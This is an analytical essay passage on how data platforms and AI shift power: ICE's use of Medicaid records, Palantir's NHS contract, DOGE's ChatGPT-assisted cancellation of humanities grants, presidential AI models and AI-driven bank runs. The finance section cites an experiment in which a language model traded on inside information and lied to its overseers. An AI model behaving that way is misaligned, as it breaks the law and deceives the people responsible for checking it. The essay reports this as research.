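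ICE had also passed the January data to Palantir. The company said its staff use customers' data only to help integrate and analyse it, and that it had deleted the file on the government's instructions. When the states asked how officials had confirmed the deletion, they learned that ICE had shared the data in a Microsoft Teams chat and that the file was no longer in it.

The most recent rulings date from September 2026. Chhabria decided that ICE may not have the Medicaid data of immigrants with valid visas, Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data* reports. He was sceptical about giving it data on people with temporary protection from deportation, and told the two sides to agree on the exact limits. His decision covers only data from the 22 states. A federal judge in New York refused to block a wider plan by the US health department to share aid recipients' information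 with other agencies. According to Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*, the nonprofits that brought the case had not shown that recipients faced irreparable harm.

### From an address to an arrest

*404 Media's ‘ELITE’* describes a tool that Palantir was developing for ICE. The tool fills a map with people who might be deported, opens a dossier on each one and gives a "confidence score" for their current address. ICE uses the map to find places where many such people may live. The report is based on internal ICE material, procurement records and an ICE official's sworn testimony. A user guide published in 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE* lists the health department, which includes CMS, among the sources of data for the score.

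It is less clear how much of this is AI. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre quotes the guide as promising "advanced analytics", which could mean machine learning or a fairly simple formula that ranks addresses by age and source. Fortune (2026) also reports a $30 million contract for ImmigrationOS, which it describes as an AI platform for tracking immigrants' movements. But ICE could send officers to an address in a Medicaid file without any AI. Software helps when the agency has millions of addresses, many of them out of date, and has to choose where to send a limited number of officers.

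The published evidence does not show that the unlawfully shared January file entered ELITE, and ICE told the court that it had not used its July copy for law enforcement. Repurposing health data can still change behaviour before it leads to any arrest. In statements for the lawsuit, state officials and healthcare providers described immigrants leaving Medicaid and avoiding emergency care. These statements come from one side, but Chhabria relied on the states' evidence when he found that the policy threatened to disrupt Medicaid significantly.

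### England's NHS platform

Palantir also runs the Federated Data Platform of England's National Health Service (NHS). The main concern here is supplier control, because there is no documented case of the police or immigration authorities using the platform. The platform combines information such as waiting lists, operating theatre schedules and discharge plans. A hospital manager can use it to fill an empty theatre slot or see which patients are ready to go home, and neither task requires AI.

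NHS England, which manages the service, awarded Palantir the contract in 2023. It is worth up to £330 million over seven years, according to *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026). The first term is three years, with optional extensions of two years, one year and one year. NHS England's *Contract explainer* states that ministers decide on extensions and that Palantir's only right is to provide the service. The data remain "under NHS control at all times", according to a statement in Digital Health News' *FDP ‘here to stay’ says Patel as Palantir contract faces review*.

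According to the minutes in NHS England's *Transformation Check and Challenge Group* (2026), the platform's products do not process immigration or residency status. This is a stronger protection than a promise about use, since nobody can copy information from a system that doesn't contain it. But NHS England could later change what the products include, and the NHS already holds a limited amount of this information elsewhere to charge some patients for care.

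By June 2026, 168 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, and 24 groups of regional care boards had signed up to the platform, though signing up does not mean using it every day, according to a minister's answer on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. According to another answer on the site, the government has not formally required trusts to join, but its planning framework expects all of them to be using the main products by the 2028/29 financial year. The Executive Brief's *England patients can't opt out of Palantir NHS data platform* reports that a health minister told MPs the national opt-out, which lets people keep their records out of research and planning, does not currently apply to the platform.

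### The case for the platform and the case against

Baroness Merron, a health minister, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that the platform had enabled nearly 100,000 extra operations, reduced unnecessary bed days by 15% and removed more than 600,000 patients from waiting lists (Parallel Parliament, *NHS*, 2026). In 2025 it was among the 14% of major government programmes that official assessors rated "Green", meaning on track.

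These figures are hard to interpret without a comparison. Hospitals were also trying to shorten their waiting lists in other ways, and a patient can come off a list because the entry was out of date. *WIN* (2026), by Good Law Project, which campaigns against the contract, calls the claimed benefits "debunked". Imperial College London is leading an independent review, but its final report is due in 2029, too late for ministers to use when they write the next tender.

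Much of the opposition concerns trust and dependence, regardless of how well the platform performs. In the same Lords debate, a member said that the care board for Greater Manchester, which serves 2.8 million patients, considered the platform poor value and a serious problem for public trust. In June 2026, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned in *Rewiring the state* that the public sector depends on a few technology companies, including Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. It added that the government seemed "worryingly comfortable with this".

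On 16 November 2026, health minister James Frith told MPs that the government would extend the contract by two years, to March 2029, and then replace it. The tender for the new contract will begin in the second half of 2027 and will favour open standards, which make it easier to move data between suppliers. Frith did not say whether Palantir may bid. The campaign group Good Law Project welcomed the end date, but Tom Hegarty of Foxglove, another campaign group, complained that ministers could have ended the contract now (Hegarty 2026, in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*).

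### Why leaving takes years

Switching costs are the money, time and disruption involved in replacing a supplier. In a hospital data system, they build up in steps.

1. Each hospital connects its records to the platform. Hospitals store data in different ways, so engineers have to match each hospital's records to a common structure.
2. Staff come to rely on the platform for everyday tasks such as planning operations, and the old spreadsheets and systems fall out of use.
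3. To leave, the NHS has to move the data, rebuild the connections and tools in new software, and train staff again.
4. Hospitals can't close while this happens, so they have to run both systems for a time and pay for both.
5. The supplier knows all this when it negotiates the next contract.

The cost of switching gives the current supplier bargaining power. If a rival charges p a year, switching costs S in total and the new contract lasts T years, the customer saves money by staying as long as the current supplier charges less than p + S/T a year. In an invented example where the rival charges £40 million a year, switching costs £100 million and the contract lasts five years, the current supplier can charge up to £60 million a year. For a two-year contract the limit rises to £90 million, because the customer has less time to recover the cost of switching. A contract that fixes the price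 of extensions in advance can prevent such an increase. The formula leaves out disruption to patients, which ministers may fear more than the bill.

The argument over the NHS extension was largely about the fourth step. According to the Financial Times, a government review found it impractical to replace Palantir in the four months left in its first term. Hegarty's *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir's NHS contract* (2026) replied that the contract obliges Palantir to provide support for up to 24 months after termination. Even if the review was right, the NHS could have ended the contract and used those months to move, although switching would have taken just as much work. Louis Mosley, who heads Palantir's UK business, said that ending the contract early would "harm patient care" (*Government considers use of break clause in Palantir NHS contract*, Digital Health News,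 2026). He has a commercial interest, but care could suffer if a hospital lost a tool before it had a replacement.

The new timetable is tight because the government expects the tender to take 18 months. Unless it starts by the end of September 2027, it will finish after the contract ends in March 2029. Even a prompt start leaves only a few months to move the hospitals to a new supplier. If the planning framework succeeds, every trust will be using the platform by the end of the 2028/29 financial year, also in March 2029, so the NHS will be due to change supplier when switching is hardest. Ministers could then use the support period or one of the remaining one-year extensions, which would keep Palantir in place longer than they have announced.

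Palantir has gained influence over when it could be replaced and how much that would cost, but not over who gets treatment, and ministers can still remove it. This shift of power is much smaller than in the other two cases, although it affects a larger share of the population.

### Who could refuse, and who could appeal

| System | What came together | Who could refuse | Who could appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
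| Henan health codes | Depositors' identities and the power to confine people | The three people told to change the codes; none is known to have refused | Depositors could only complain to officials and the media |
| US Medicaid records | Patients' addresses and the power to arrest and deport | Officials objected, but the sharing went ahead | States, in federal court |
| NHS platform | Hospital records and one company's software | Trusts, for now; patients can't opt out | MPs can press ministers, who decide on extensions |

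The officials in Henan broke the rules and lost control of the situation within days. In the United States, the court found the core of the transfer lawful, so ICE has gained a lasting claim to the addresses of people who are in the country unlawfully. The Zhengzhou officials had only brief, deniable use of the health code. The American case is the clearer example of a durable shift of power between institutions, though someone looking for illegal acts would find the Chinese case more easily.

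Appeals also required someone with the means to bring them. A Medicaid patient would rarely learn that CMS had shared their file, and an immigrant without legal status would take a serious risk by suing. The states could sue because they help run Medicaid, stood to lose money if patients stayed away, and had lawyers. The depositors in Henan had no comparable institution to act for them. The court's order does not protect patients in the 28 states that did not join the case, even though their records are in the same federal databases.

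## Payments and grants in the US government: fewer officials who can refuse

US government officials objected to sharing Medicaid records with immigration officers, but the sharing went ahead. Two other disputes from 2025 show more clearly how much effect such objections have, because both concerned money that Congress had already approved. AI did not cause the first dispute, which was at the Treasury. In the second, two officials used ChatGPT to help cancel more than 1,400 grants.

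### How a federal payment reaches a bank account

The Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service makes nearly nine in ten federal payments, including pensions, tax refunds and money owed to contractors. A typical payment goes through four steps.

1. An agency decides that it owes someone money under a programme that Congress has funded.
2. A certifying officer at the agency confirms that the payment is lawful and the details are correct. The officer is personally liable for improper payments, which is a strong reason to refuse a doubtful one, and can ask the head of Congress's audit office for a legal decision in difficult cases.
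3. The agency sends the certified payment to the Fiscal Service, which checks that the file is in order and comes from someone authorised to certify it.
4. The Fiscal Service sends the money.

The Treasury normally pays what an agency has certified without reconsidering the agency's decision, so objections to a payment's purpose or legality belong in the first two steps. This division of labour also spreads power across agencies. A presidential aide who wants to stop payments by twenty agencies has to win over officials in all twenty, but someone who can stop them at the third step needs to control only one bureau.

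### The official who said no

In January 2025, President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an office within the Executive Office of the President, to cut spending and modernise government software. He ordered agencies to give it "full and prompt access" to their unclassified records and computer systems.

According to press reports, Tom Krause, a software executive working with DOGE, wanted the Treasury to halt payments by USAID, the foreign aid agency. David Lebryk, then the Treasury's most senior career official, replied that he did not believe the Treasury could legally stop a payment that an agency had certified. The department put him on leave, and he announced his retirement at the end of the month. Scott Bessent, the new Treasury secretary, approved access to the payment systems for Krause and a young engineer, Marko Elez. The Treasury described this access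 as read-only. One of its officials later told a court that staff had mistakenly given Elez the ability to change one database, though they found no sign that he had used it.

Nineteen states sued, and on 8 February a federal judge in New York temporarily barred DOGE staff and other political appointees from the systems. On 21 February Judge Jeannette Vargas issued a longer-lasting injunction. She found that the Treasury had probably broken the law by rushing to grant access without enough thought about the risks, but she did not rule out access if the department granted it properly. In March a federal judge in Washington declined to block access in a separate case. Vargas allowed access for one staff member in April, subject to training, and for several more in May. The government appealed against the New York injunction, and Sekulow, Moelker and Harrell's *Amicus Brief in Support of the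 Defendants-Appellants* backed the appeal on behalf of the American Center for Law and Justice, a conservative legal group.

This was a dispute about access and authority. Anyone with the right login and a list of payments to stop could have done what the states feared without AI. Vargas's injunction also dealt with access to sensitive records. It did not settle whether the Treasury may stop a certified payment, the issue behind Lebryk's refusal. His refusal was well founded in law, but the department could carry on without him.

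### How two people cancelled 1,400 grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that pays for research, books, archives and museum projects. Its normal review is slow and involves many people. Expert panels assess each application, staff make recommendations, and a council of 26 private citizens advises the chair, who decides. Chairs have followed the council's advice more than 90% of the time. The NEH almost never took back a grant it had awarded. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about two decades, could remember only "a couple" of terminations, where recipients had broken the terms.

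McMahon found in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026) that a different process replaced all this in spring 2025. Trump had ordered agencies to end grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NEH staff reviewed grants awarded under President Biden and rated each one's connection to DEI and a few related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. On 12 March, two DOGE staff members, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders. Both were in their twenties and had never worked in government or managed grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

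Fox then used ChatGPT to find more grants to cancel among those that staff had marked as not applicable. He gave it short descriptions from a spreadsheet, 1,162 of them according to the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs. For each one he asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and requested a factual answer of under 120 characters, starting with yes or no. Fox did not define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications.

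ChatGPT gave many absurd answers. It labelled as DEI a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. It also labelled as DEI a plan to digitise old medical books with paper flaps, because the project would promote "inclusivity in digitization efforts". *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (Collins, 2026) mentions an anthology of stories by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union.

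Michael McDonald, the acting chair, did not know that the explanations came from ChatGPT. On 31 March, Fox told him that DOGE was under "pressure from the top" and would prefer him to "remain on our side". Cavanaugh later testified that no such pressure had come from the White House and that the message was a tactic to speed things up. The next day McDonald asked them to spare grants where the spreadsheet showed no link to DEI, but added that "it's your decision". They refused. Fox drafted the termination letters and sent them from an address outside the NEH, with McDonald's name at the bottom. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 grants awarded under Biden.

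### How much ChatGPT mattered

These figures suggest that ChatGPT had little influence on which grants survived, because so few were spared that a "no" from ChatGPT can't have protected many projects. McDonald described the aim as a "clean slate", and Wolfson testified that Fox and Cavanaugh wanted to remove anything that did not fit the new administration's priorities, whether or not it concerned DEI.

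ChatGPT saved Fox and Cavanaugh more writing than reading. If they had divided the 1,162 descriptions between them and spent a minute on each, they would have finished in about ten hours. Writing a reason for every grant would have taken longer. Programme staff who know the projects normally write such reasons, and they might have objected that a book about plastics has nothing to do with diversity. ChatGPT's output looked like a case-by-case review, but none of those staff took part. Brett Bobley, the agency's chief information officer, told one grant recipient that NEH staff "didn't realize it was happening".

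The shift of authority itself is well documented. Congress gave the chair the power to award grants, and Trump's orders gave DOGE only an advisory role, but for a few weeks two advisers made the decisions and the chair only signed them. The advisers would probably have been able to do this with keyword searches alone.

### The ruling of 7 May 2026

McMahon ruled for the scholars and their organisations on three grounds. The cancellations violated freedom of speech, because DOGE had chosen which grants to cancel based on the views it saw in them. They violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by singling out projects about particular races, religions and other groups. And DOGE had no legal authority to cancel NEH grants. She permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations.

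The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon answered that there "is no distinction to be drawn here between the Government and ChatGPT", as quoted by SDNY Blog, which covers the federal court in Manhattan. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, and nobody had meaningfully checked whether the answers made sense. If she had accepted that argument, officials could have avoided responsibility for an unlawful choice by asking a chatbot to make it.

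The government appealed on 6 July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* reports that the equal protection question is now before the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit.

Even if the ruling stands, it can't undo everything. Thirteen months passed between the cancellations and the judgment, although an order in July 2025 had stopped the NEH from giving the money to anyone else. Some scholars had taken unpaid leave because their grants required it. A court can also order an agency to restore a grant much more easily than it can rebuild the office that reviewed it. McMahon dismissed claims about the NEH's closed programmes and lost staff, and the scholarly associations have appealed separately against that dismissal,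 as ACLS's *federal judge rules to restore national endowment of the arts funding* explains.

### The unitary executive

The legal dispute over who may cancel a grant is part of a much older one about who controls the US government's roughly three million civilian employees. The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to a single president. According to the unitary executive theory, all executive authority therefore belongs to the president, who must be able to direct everyone who uses it. In practice the dispute has mostly been about whom the president can fire, since officials who can be fired at any time have good reason to obey. In 1935 the Supreme Court allowed Congress to protect the heads of some agencies from being fired at will. By 2020 a majority of the court had moved strongly towards the unitary view.

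A president who controls the top jobs is still far removed from most decisions. In his lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota who once worked at the Justice Department, recalls what Harry Truman predicted for Dwight Eisenhower, the general elected to succeed him: he would sit in the Oval Office giving orders, "And nothing will happen." Rozenshtein thinks AI could change this through five mechanisms, each of which would remove a practical limit on the presidency.

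| Mechanism | The limit until now | How AI could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers | Emergencies were rare and came to an end | Constant AI-assisted attacks justify permanent emergency measures |
| Perfect enforcement | Too few officials to pursue every offence | Software detects every violation and starts a case |
| Information dominance | Messages cost money and staff time | The government sends each citizen a different message, in huge numbers |
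| The national security black box | Congress and courts could examine decisions, if slowly | Secret systems that nobody can fully explain act within seconds |
| Control of the executive branch | One person can't supervise millions | A model trained on the president's views checks decisions everywhere |

The first four would let a president do more, and the fifth would determine who in the government has a say in how it's done. Perfect enforcement is less obviously a threat than the others because it only means applying laws that Congress has passed, but Congress set many penalties on the assumption that officials would overlook minor offences. If every visa overstay or small tax error led to a case, the total punishment would be far harsher than legislators intended. Officers would still have to make the arrests, however.

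### A model of the president's opinions

For the fifth mechanism, Rozenshtein imagines training a model on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts. An official writing a rule on wetlands or organic food labels would have to check it with the model first. White House staff would regularly show the president a sample of the model's decisions and use the president's reactions to correct the model. A president could then have an "opinion" on thousands of questions that no president has time to think about.

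Rozenshtein's real example is DOGE's use of Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to mass emails, including one that asked what they had done that week. This is weak evidence, because Rozenshtein says he doesn't know how far the work got and calls DOGE largely "a sort of shambles" in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview by the law professor Jack Goldsmith.

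Goldsmith doubts other parts of the idea. Presidents change their minds, so a model might have no stable preferences to learn. Presidents also learn from arguments between departments, and would lose this if every official consulted the same software. He is also very sceptical that the US government could build such a system within three to five years. Rozenshtein concedes much of this but argues that the model would only have to follow a president's wishes more closely than a long chain of human subordinates does. He would consider even a 10% more powerful presidency a very big change. He expects the model to matter least for famous decisions, where close aides are already involved, and most for routine ones. He thinks it would be fairly easy to build a model that scores every asylum application and to adjust it until it approves almost nobody or almost everybody.

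In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, Jason DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, expects the greater change to come from information flowing up to the president. He describes a single system in the Oval Office that draws on data from every department and advises the president directly. Most current rules on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which do not legally bind the president. The Treasury dispute fits this account better than Rozenshtein's, because DOGE gained access to central data there. A president who can see every payment depends less on department heads to explain where the money goes. But DiNapoli warns that a system that tends to flatter its user could become an echo chamber at the top of government.

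Federal agencies are adopting AI quickly, though from a low base. Rozenshtein mentions a ninefold rise in generative AI uses within a year. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found such a rise in the official inventories of 11 agencies, from 32 uses in 2023 to 282 in 2024. Uses of all kinds of AI grew from 571 to 1,110. The inventories count a tool that summarises meetings the same as one that helps decide who gets a benefit, so the totals are a poor measure of power. They can also miss improvised uses, such as an official pasting grant descriptions into a chatbot, because nobody would think to list them.

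### Have practical limits really restrained presidents?

Rozenshtein claims that the "real constraint on presidential power has always been practical, not constitutional". Cavanaugh's testimony partly supports this. He said DOGE worked fast "to avoid Government employees dragging their feet on cancellations". People carrying out a president's programme evidently saw slow officials as an obstacle to plan for.

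But in both disputes the officials' resistance ended within weeks, when Lebryk left and McDonald gave in. The law was the stronger constraint. Judges limited access to the Treasury's records and restored the grants. Truman's own experience also counts against the claim. In 1952, the year he joked about Eisenhower, the Supreme Court made him give up the steel mills he had seized during the Korean War. McMahon relied on that decision when she ruled that a president can't create powers for DOGE by executive order.

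Court cases are a biased sample, however, because nobody sues when an official quietly delays a bad order until it is forgotten. These limits may therefore be stronger than the published record suggests. Legal and practical limits also support each other. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, point out that the law protects federal employees who refuse to break it, and that those who obey an illegal order may face prosecution under a later president. Similarly, a certifying officer's fear of having to repay the money is a practical restraint that exists only because of a statute.

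O'Keefe and colleagues argue that, by default, AI systems would have none of these reasons to refuse, and the same concern applies to soldiers. AI systems also would not leak. In the NEH case, software built to keep government secrets would not have told grant recipients in writing that DOGE had made the decision, as Bobley and a colleague did. McMahon cited their messages as evidence that the chair had not made it.

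DOGE sent more than 1,400 nearly identical letters in three days, so the recipients could challenge them together. A model that made asylum decisions slightly stricter would instead produce thousands of separate refusals, each with its own file and plausible reasons, and there would be no presidential order for a court to strike down. Courts have always left most such decisions to officials, so replacing those officials would remove the most restraint here.

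### The case for more control

Many people would welcome a president with more control over the bureaucracy, because voters elect the president but not the officials who delay the president's policies. Goldsmith notes that presidents as different as Thomas Jefferson and Franklin Roosevelt tried to impose their will on the bureaucracy. He asks why the result should be called a dictatorship if the software obeys the law and the president was elected. Neither he, Rozenshtein, nor O'Keefe and colleagues want to keep AI out of government. O'Keefe and colleagues see real benefits for efficiency and democratic responsiveness, and Rozenshtein adds that automated decisions could be fairer because people in the same circumstances would get the same decision.

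This argument is strongest where Congress has left a choice to the president. If a new administration may lawfully set different priorities for inspections, it's hard to see why officials who dislike those priorities should be able to delay them. Rozenshtein replies by imagining the same tools in the other party's hands. He also thinks that a balance between the president, Congress and the permanent bureaucracy may reflect the public's wishes better than one official can.

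The argument that civil servants should defer to an elected president is much weaker in the case of the National Endowment for the Humanities, because voters elect Congress too. The law that created the agency tells it to support work reflecting the culture of minority and tribal communities. DOGE treated such subjects as grounds for cancelling grants. A civil servant who resisted would have been defending one elected branch's decision against another. Building software that recognises such a conflict and refuses an unlawful order is still an unsolved problem.

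AI could make decisions easier to audit, and the NEH case offers some support for this. Fox's spreadsheet preserved the prompt and ChatGPT's answers, so the scholars' lawyers could show why a history of plastics had counted as DEI. An official's unspoken reasons would have been harder to recover. But the lawyers had to fight for the evidence of ChatGPT's use. In July 2025, before the scholars could demand documents or question witnesses, McMahon decided that they had not yet shown they were likely to prove that DOGE had exceeded its authority. The government then produced only 27 documents at first, none of which showed that DOGE had used ChatGPT. In December McMahon ordered a proper search, and the government handed over about 3,700 more. She later ruled for the scholars on three claims, including the claim that DOGE had exceeded its authority.

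## AI in finance: private firms, public authorities and frozen accounts

The US Treasury dispute was about money the government pays out. Most other money moves through private banks, which the state supervises and can order to freeze a customer's account. AI could weaken the state's control over the banks but strengthen its control over their customers.

### Supervisors and the firms they supervise

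Central banks and financial regulators limit the risks that banks take and step in when a crisis threatens. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024), Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada argue that these authorities are "already losing an arms race with the private sector".

Much of what supervisors know about a bank comes from PDF reports, database dumps, periodic inspections and conversations. The bank can use AI to search for gaps in rules such as the leverage ratio, which limits how much it may borrow relative to its capital. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, suggest that AI could find derivatives contracts that have the same economic effect as borrowing but count differently under the rule. Supervisors have to watch the whole system with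 fewer resources than the bank, which needs to find only one such gap.

The threat of fines and lost bonuses restrains bankers but not software. Danielsson and Uthemann cite an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, who instructed a language model to obey securities law and maximise profit. When the model received inside information, it traded illegally and lied to its human overseers. But a bank that used such a model would still have to pay the fine, so it has a reason to keep the model under control.

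This argument is mostly about incentives, and Danielsson and Uthemann don't measure how often AI has helped a bank get round a rule. Their earlier paper, *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023), also notes that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority increasingly uses AI to develop and enforce its rules.

### A run by two banks

AI could also make a crisis too fast for supervisors to stop. When a shock hits, a bank can either stay, by holding its investments and continuing to lend, or run, by selling assets and withdrawing money as fast as possible. If other banks run, their sales push prices down, and the last bank to sell may go bankrupt. Each bank therefore gains more from running when others run, which economists call strategic complementarity.

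An invented example with two banks shows how this works. The table gives one bank's payoff.

| | The other bank stays | The other bank runs |
|---|---|---|
| This bank stays | 10 | 0 |
| This bank runs | 6 | 4 |

Running makes this bank worse off by 4 if the other bank stays, and better off by 4 if the other bank runs too. Let q be this bank's estimate of the probability that the other will stay. Staying is then worth 10q on average, and running is worth 6q + 4(1 − q), or 4 + 2q. Staying is better only if 10q is greater than 4 + 2q, so q must be above one half. Two healthy banks can therefore end up with 4 each instead of 10 just because each doubts that the other will stay.

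Suppose each bank has software that may raise an alarm after bad news, and each expects the other to run if its alarm goes off. If the banks use different models and data, a bank whose alarm goes off might see a 40% chance that the other's has too. Then q is 0.6 and it stays. If both banks rent the same system, that chance might be 90%. Then q is 0.1, and both run on the same news without communicating.

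Similar systems can also reassure banks, because a bank whose system raises no alarm can be fairly sure that the other bank's system hasn't raised one either. Even after an alarm, both banks would stay if each expected the other to ignore it. Shared software makes banks more likely to act alike, but it doesn't determine whether they stay or leave.

### The full model

Danielsson and Uthemann use a version with many investors, some of them AI systems. The strength of the financial system, θ, is the share of investors who would have to run to cause a crisis. An investor who stays pays c, and earns b only if there is no crisis, while one who runs pays and earns nothing.

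Each investor sees an imprecise signal of θ and runs if the signal is too low. An investor on the borderline thinks any share of the others, from none to all, is equally likely to run. The chance that too few run to cause a crisis is then θ, so staying is worth bθ − c on average, which is zero at the threshold θ* = c/b. If b is 10 and c is 4, a crisis happens whenever a run by less than 40% of investors would be enough to cause one.

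AI changes the result in three ways.

- Better information leaves the threshold where it is but makes behaviour more uniform. Fewer investors run needlessly from a sound system, and almost all of them run from a weak one.
- Common data can make more than one outcome possible. If investors rely mainly on shared signals, the same system may survive or collapse depending on what they expect of one another.
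- Speed raises the threshold. Suppose a human who tries to run succeeds with probability p, an AI system always succeeds, and AI systems make up a share μ of investors. The threshold becomes θ* = (c/b)[(1 − μ)p + μ]. With c/b at 0.4 and p at 0.5, it is 0.2 without AI, 0.3 if half the investors are AI systems and 0.4 if all of them are. Faster investors get more money out, so a run can bring down a system that would have survived slower ones.

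The speed result follows almost directly from the assumption that AI is better at withdrawing money in a run. It would apply to any technology that makes withdrawals faster, and Danielsson and Uthemann don't estimate the size of the effect from data.

Older trading programs have already failed in the same way at the same time. Danielsson and Uthemann cite the crash of 1987, when markets fell by 23% in a day. Programs sold because prices were falling, which pushed prices down further and set off more selling. Several funds' algorithms did much the same in 2007. Trading halts have since contained crashes caused by high-speed trading, but Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that halts would work as well against AI that can anticipate them and trade in several markets.

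They expect AI to have the opposite effect after small shocks, because a system that predicts no crisis will buy what others are selling. Supervisors might then see calmer markets and conclude that AI had made finance safer, even as the risk of a rare, severe crisis grew. AI also has little data on such crises, because a typical rich country has a systemic crisis in only one year out of 43, and each differs in its details.

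### Shared suppliers and Aladdin

Banks' AI systems may resemble one another because the banks buy them from the same companies. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, sees "dual oligopolies" emerging, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek supplying the models and Bloomberg, the London Stock Exchange Group and S&P supplying the financial data. In a 2024 survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the top three suppliers in each category accounted for 73% of the cloud providers named, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers. These shares are based on how often firms named a supplier, which is only a rough guide to how much they depend on it.

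BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, uses its Aladdin software to manage risk and sells it to other investors. The software brings a client's holdings together and estimates, for example, how much they would lose if interest rates rose. Danielsson and Uthemann name it as a leading example of outsourced risk management and warn that such services can give users "the same blind spots". If the software underestimates the risk of one type of bond, many clients may buy too much of it. When the estimate is corrected, many may want to sell at the same time.

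This could happen with an ordinary statistical formula as well as with AI. BlackRock's influence comes from supplying the estimates on which many of its clients' investment decisions rest. The clients still make those decisions themselves, and can compare Aladdin's estimates with another model's if they are willing to pay for one.

### Three responses, and who would decide

Danielsson and Uthemann want authorities to use their own AI systems to test new rules and plan for crises. Officials would formally still make all the decisions. But in a 2025 article for the Systemic Risk Centre, Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that most authorities could afford to build such systems, and suggest that they work with domestic suppliers. Danielsson expects private firms to set up and run the systems. A central bank could then depend on the same supplier as the banks it supervises.

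Officials might also keep less control over decisions than they intended. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that AI may offer them one sensible option and one potentially disastrous one. An official who can't follow the analysis behind these options has little choice but to accept the AI's advice.

A second proposal is to connect the authority's AI to the banks' AI. The authority's system would query each bank's system about how the bank would react to a planned intervention, add up the answers and send the result back for another round. The Bank of England ran a similar but slower exercise in 2024. Banks would still make their own decisions, and the authority would learn much more about them. But if an accurate answer could lead to stricter rules, a bank would have a reason to set up its AI to give a more reassuring one, so the authority would need to compare the answers with what the bank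 later did.

The third proposal is for central banks to promise loans that a bank could take without an official's approval as soon as a market indicator crossed a set level. In the two-bank example, suppose the promise raises the payoff for staying alone from 0 to 5. Staying is then better whatever the other bank does, because the payoff is 10 rather than 6 if the other bank stays and 5 rather than 4 if it runs. If both banks believe the promise, neither runs, and the central bank may never have to lend.

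Automatic loans would move discretion from the officials who manage a crisis to whoever sets the trigger and the terms. This could make decisions more democratic, since a parliament could debate the terms in advance. Central banks usually prefer not to commit in advance, partly because banks that know exactly when help will come may take bigger risks. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest limiting this risk-taking by setting beforehand what collateral a bank must provide.

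They also describe a "strategic AI facility", which would test possible interventions during a crisis and choose the best one. It could act automatically or under human supervision. If it acted automatically, it would commit public money in a way no official had chosen, in advance or at the time.

### Has democratic power moved?

Voters and parliaments do not necessarily lose power if supervisors lose control of banks. Supervisors are mostly unelected, and a legislature can write stricter rules if banks evade the existing ones too easily. For example, it could require banks to hold much more capital, which would make them safer even if nobody understood their software.

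Elected politicians also tend to take over in the worst crises. Danielsson and Uthemann explain that only political leaders have the "necessary legitimacy" to change the law or redistribute large sums, citing Switzerland's handling of Credit Suisse. But by their own forecast, a crisis that once took weeks could be over in minutes, before ministers can meet. Ministers would still decide who pays for the losses, but they would be too late to prevent them. This would be a loss of democratic control, though it might not give anyone else more power, because no banker would have chosen the crisis either.

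### How Canada froze protesters' accounts

A government needs far less technology to use banks against its own citizens. In early 2022, protesters against Canada's Covid policies blocked central Ottawa with trucks, and others blocked several border crossings. On 14 February, the government declared a public order emergency, using the Emergencies Act for the first time. The next day, it ordered banks, credit unions, insurers and crowdfunding platforms to freeze the accounts of "designated persons". These were people or organisations engaged "directly or indirectly" in banned activities, including giving money to support a banned gathering.

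The Federal Court of Appeal later described how this worked. The national police, the RCMP, gave financial institutions information on about 57 people and organisations, drawn from criminal investigations and from vehicles in central Ottawa. The institutions then froze about 257 accounts without needing a warrant, and the order gave customers no way to challenge their designation. The institutions also had to look for other designated persons among their customers and report them to the police or the intelligence service. When they asked how, the RCMP told them to "leverage the news" and use public information from the internet and social media.

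None of this required AI. The police had a short list of names, and the banks had ordinary customer records.

Bank staff could in principle have refused to enforce the order. In openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #18 for Declaration of Emergency*, Angelina Mason of the Canadian Bankers Association said banks had to enforce it once the government had declared an emergency. Michael Hatch, who represented credit unions, said it was not his association's role to decide whether the government was acting legally.

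The institutions had some discretion over which accounts to freeze, and Mason said that banks took care to apply the order narrowly. Credit unions froze only ten accounts. But the order frightened many more people than it directly affected, because many customers didn't know how narrow the measures were. Some feared losing access to their money because of a small donation, and Hatch reported withdrawals of hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars.

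The protests lost momentum soon after the freezes began. But between 17 and 21 February, police also arrested 196 people and removed 115 vehicles from Ottawa, so it's hard to tell how much the freezes contributed. The government ended the emergency on 23 February.

### What the courts decided

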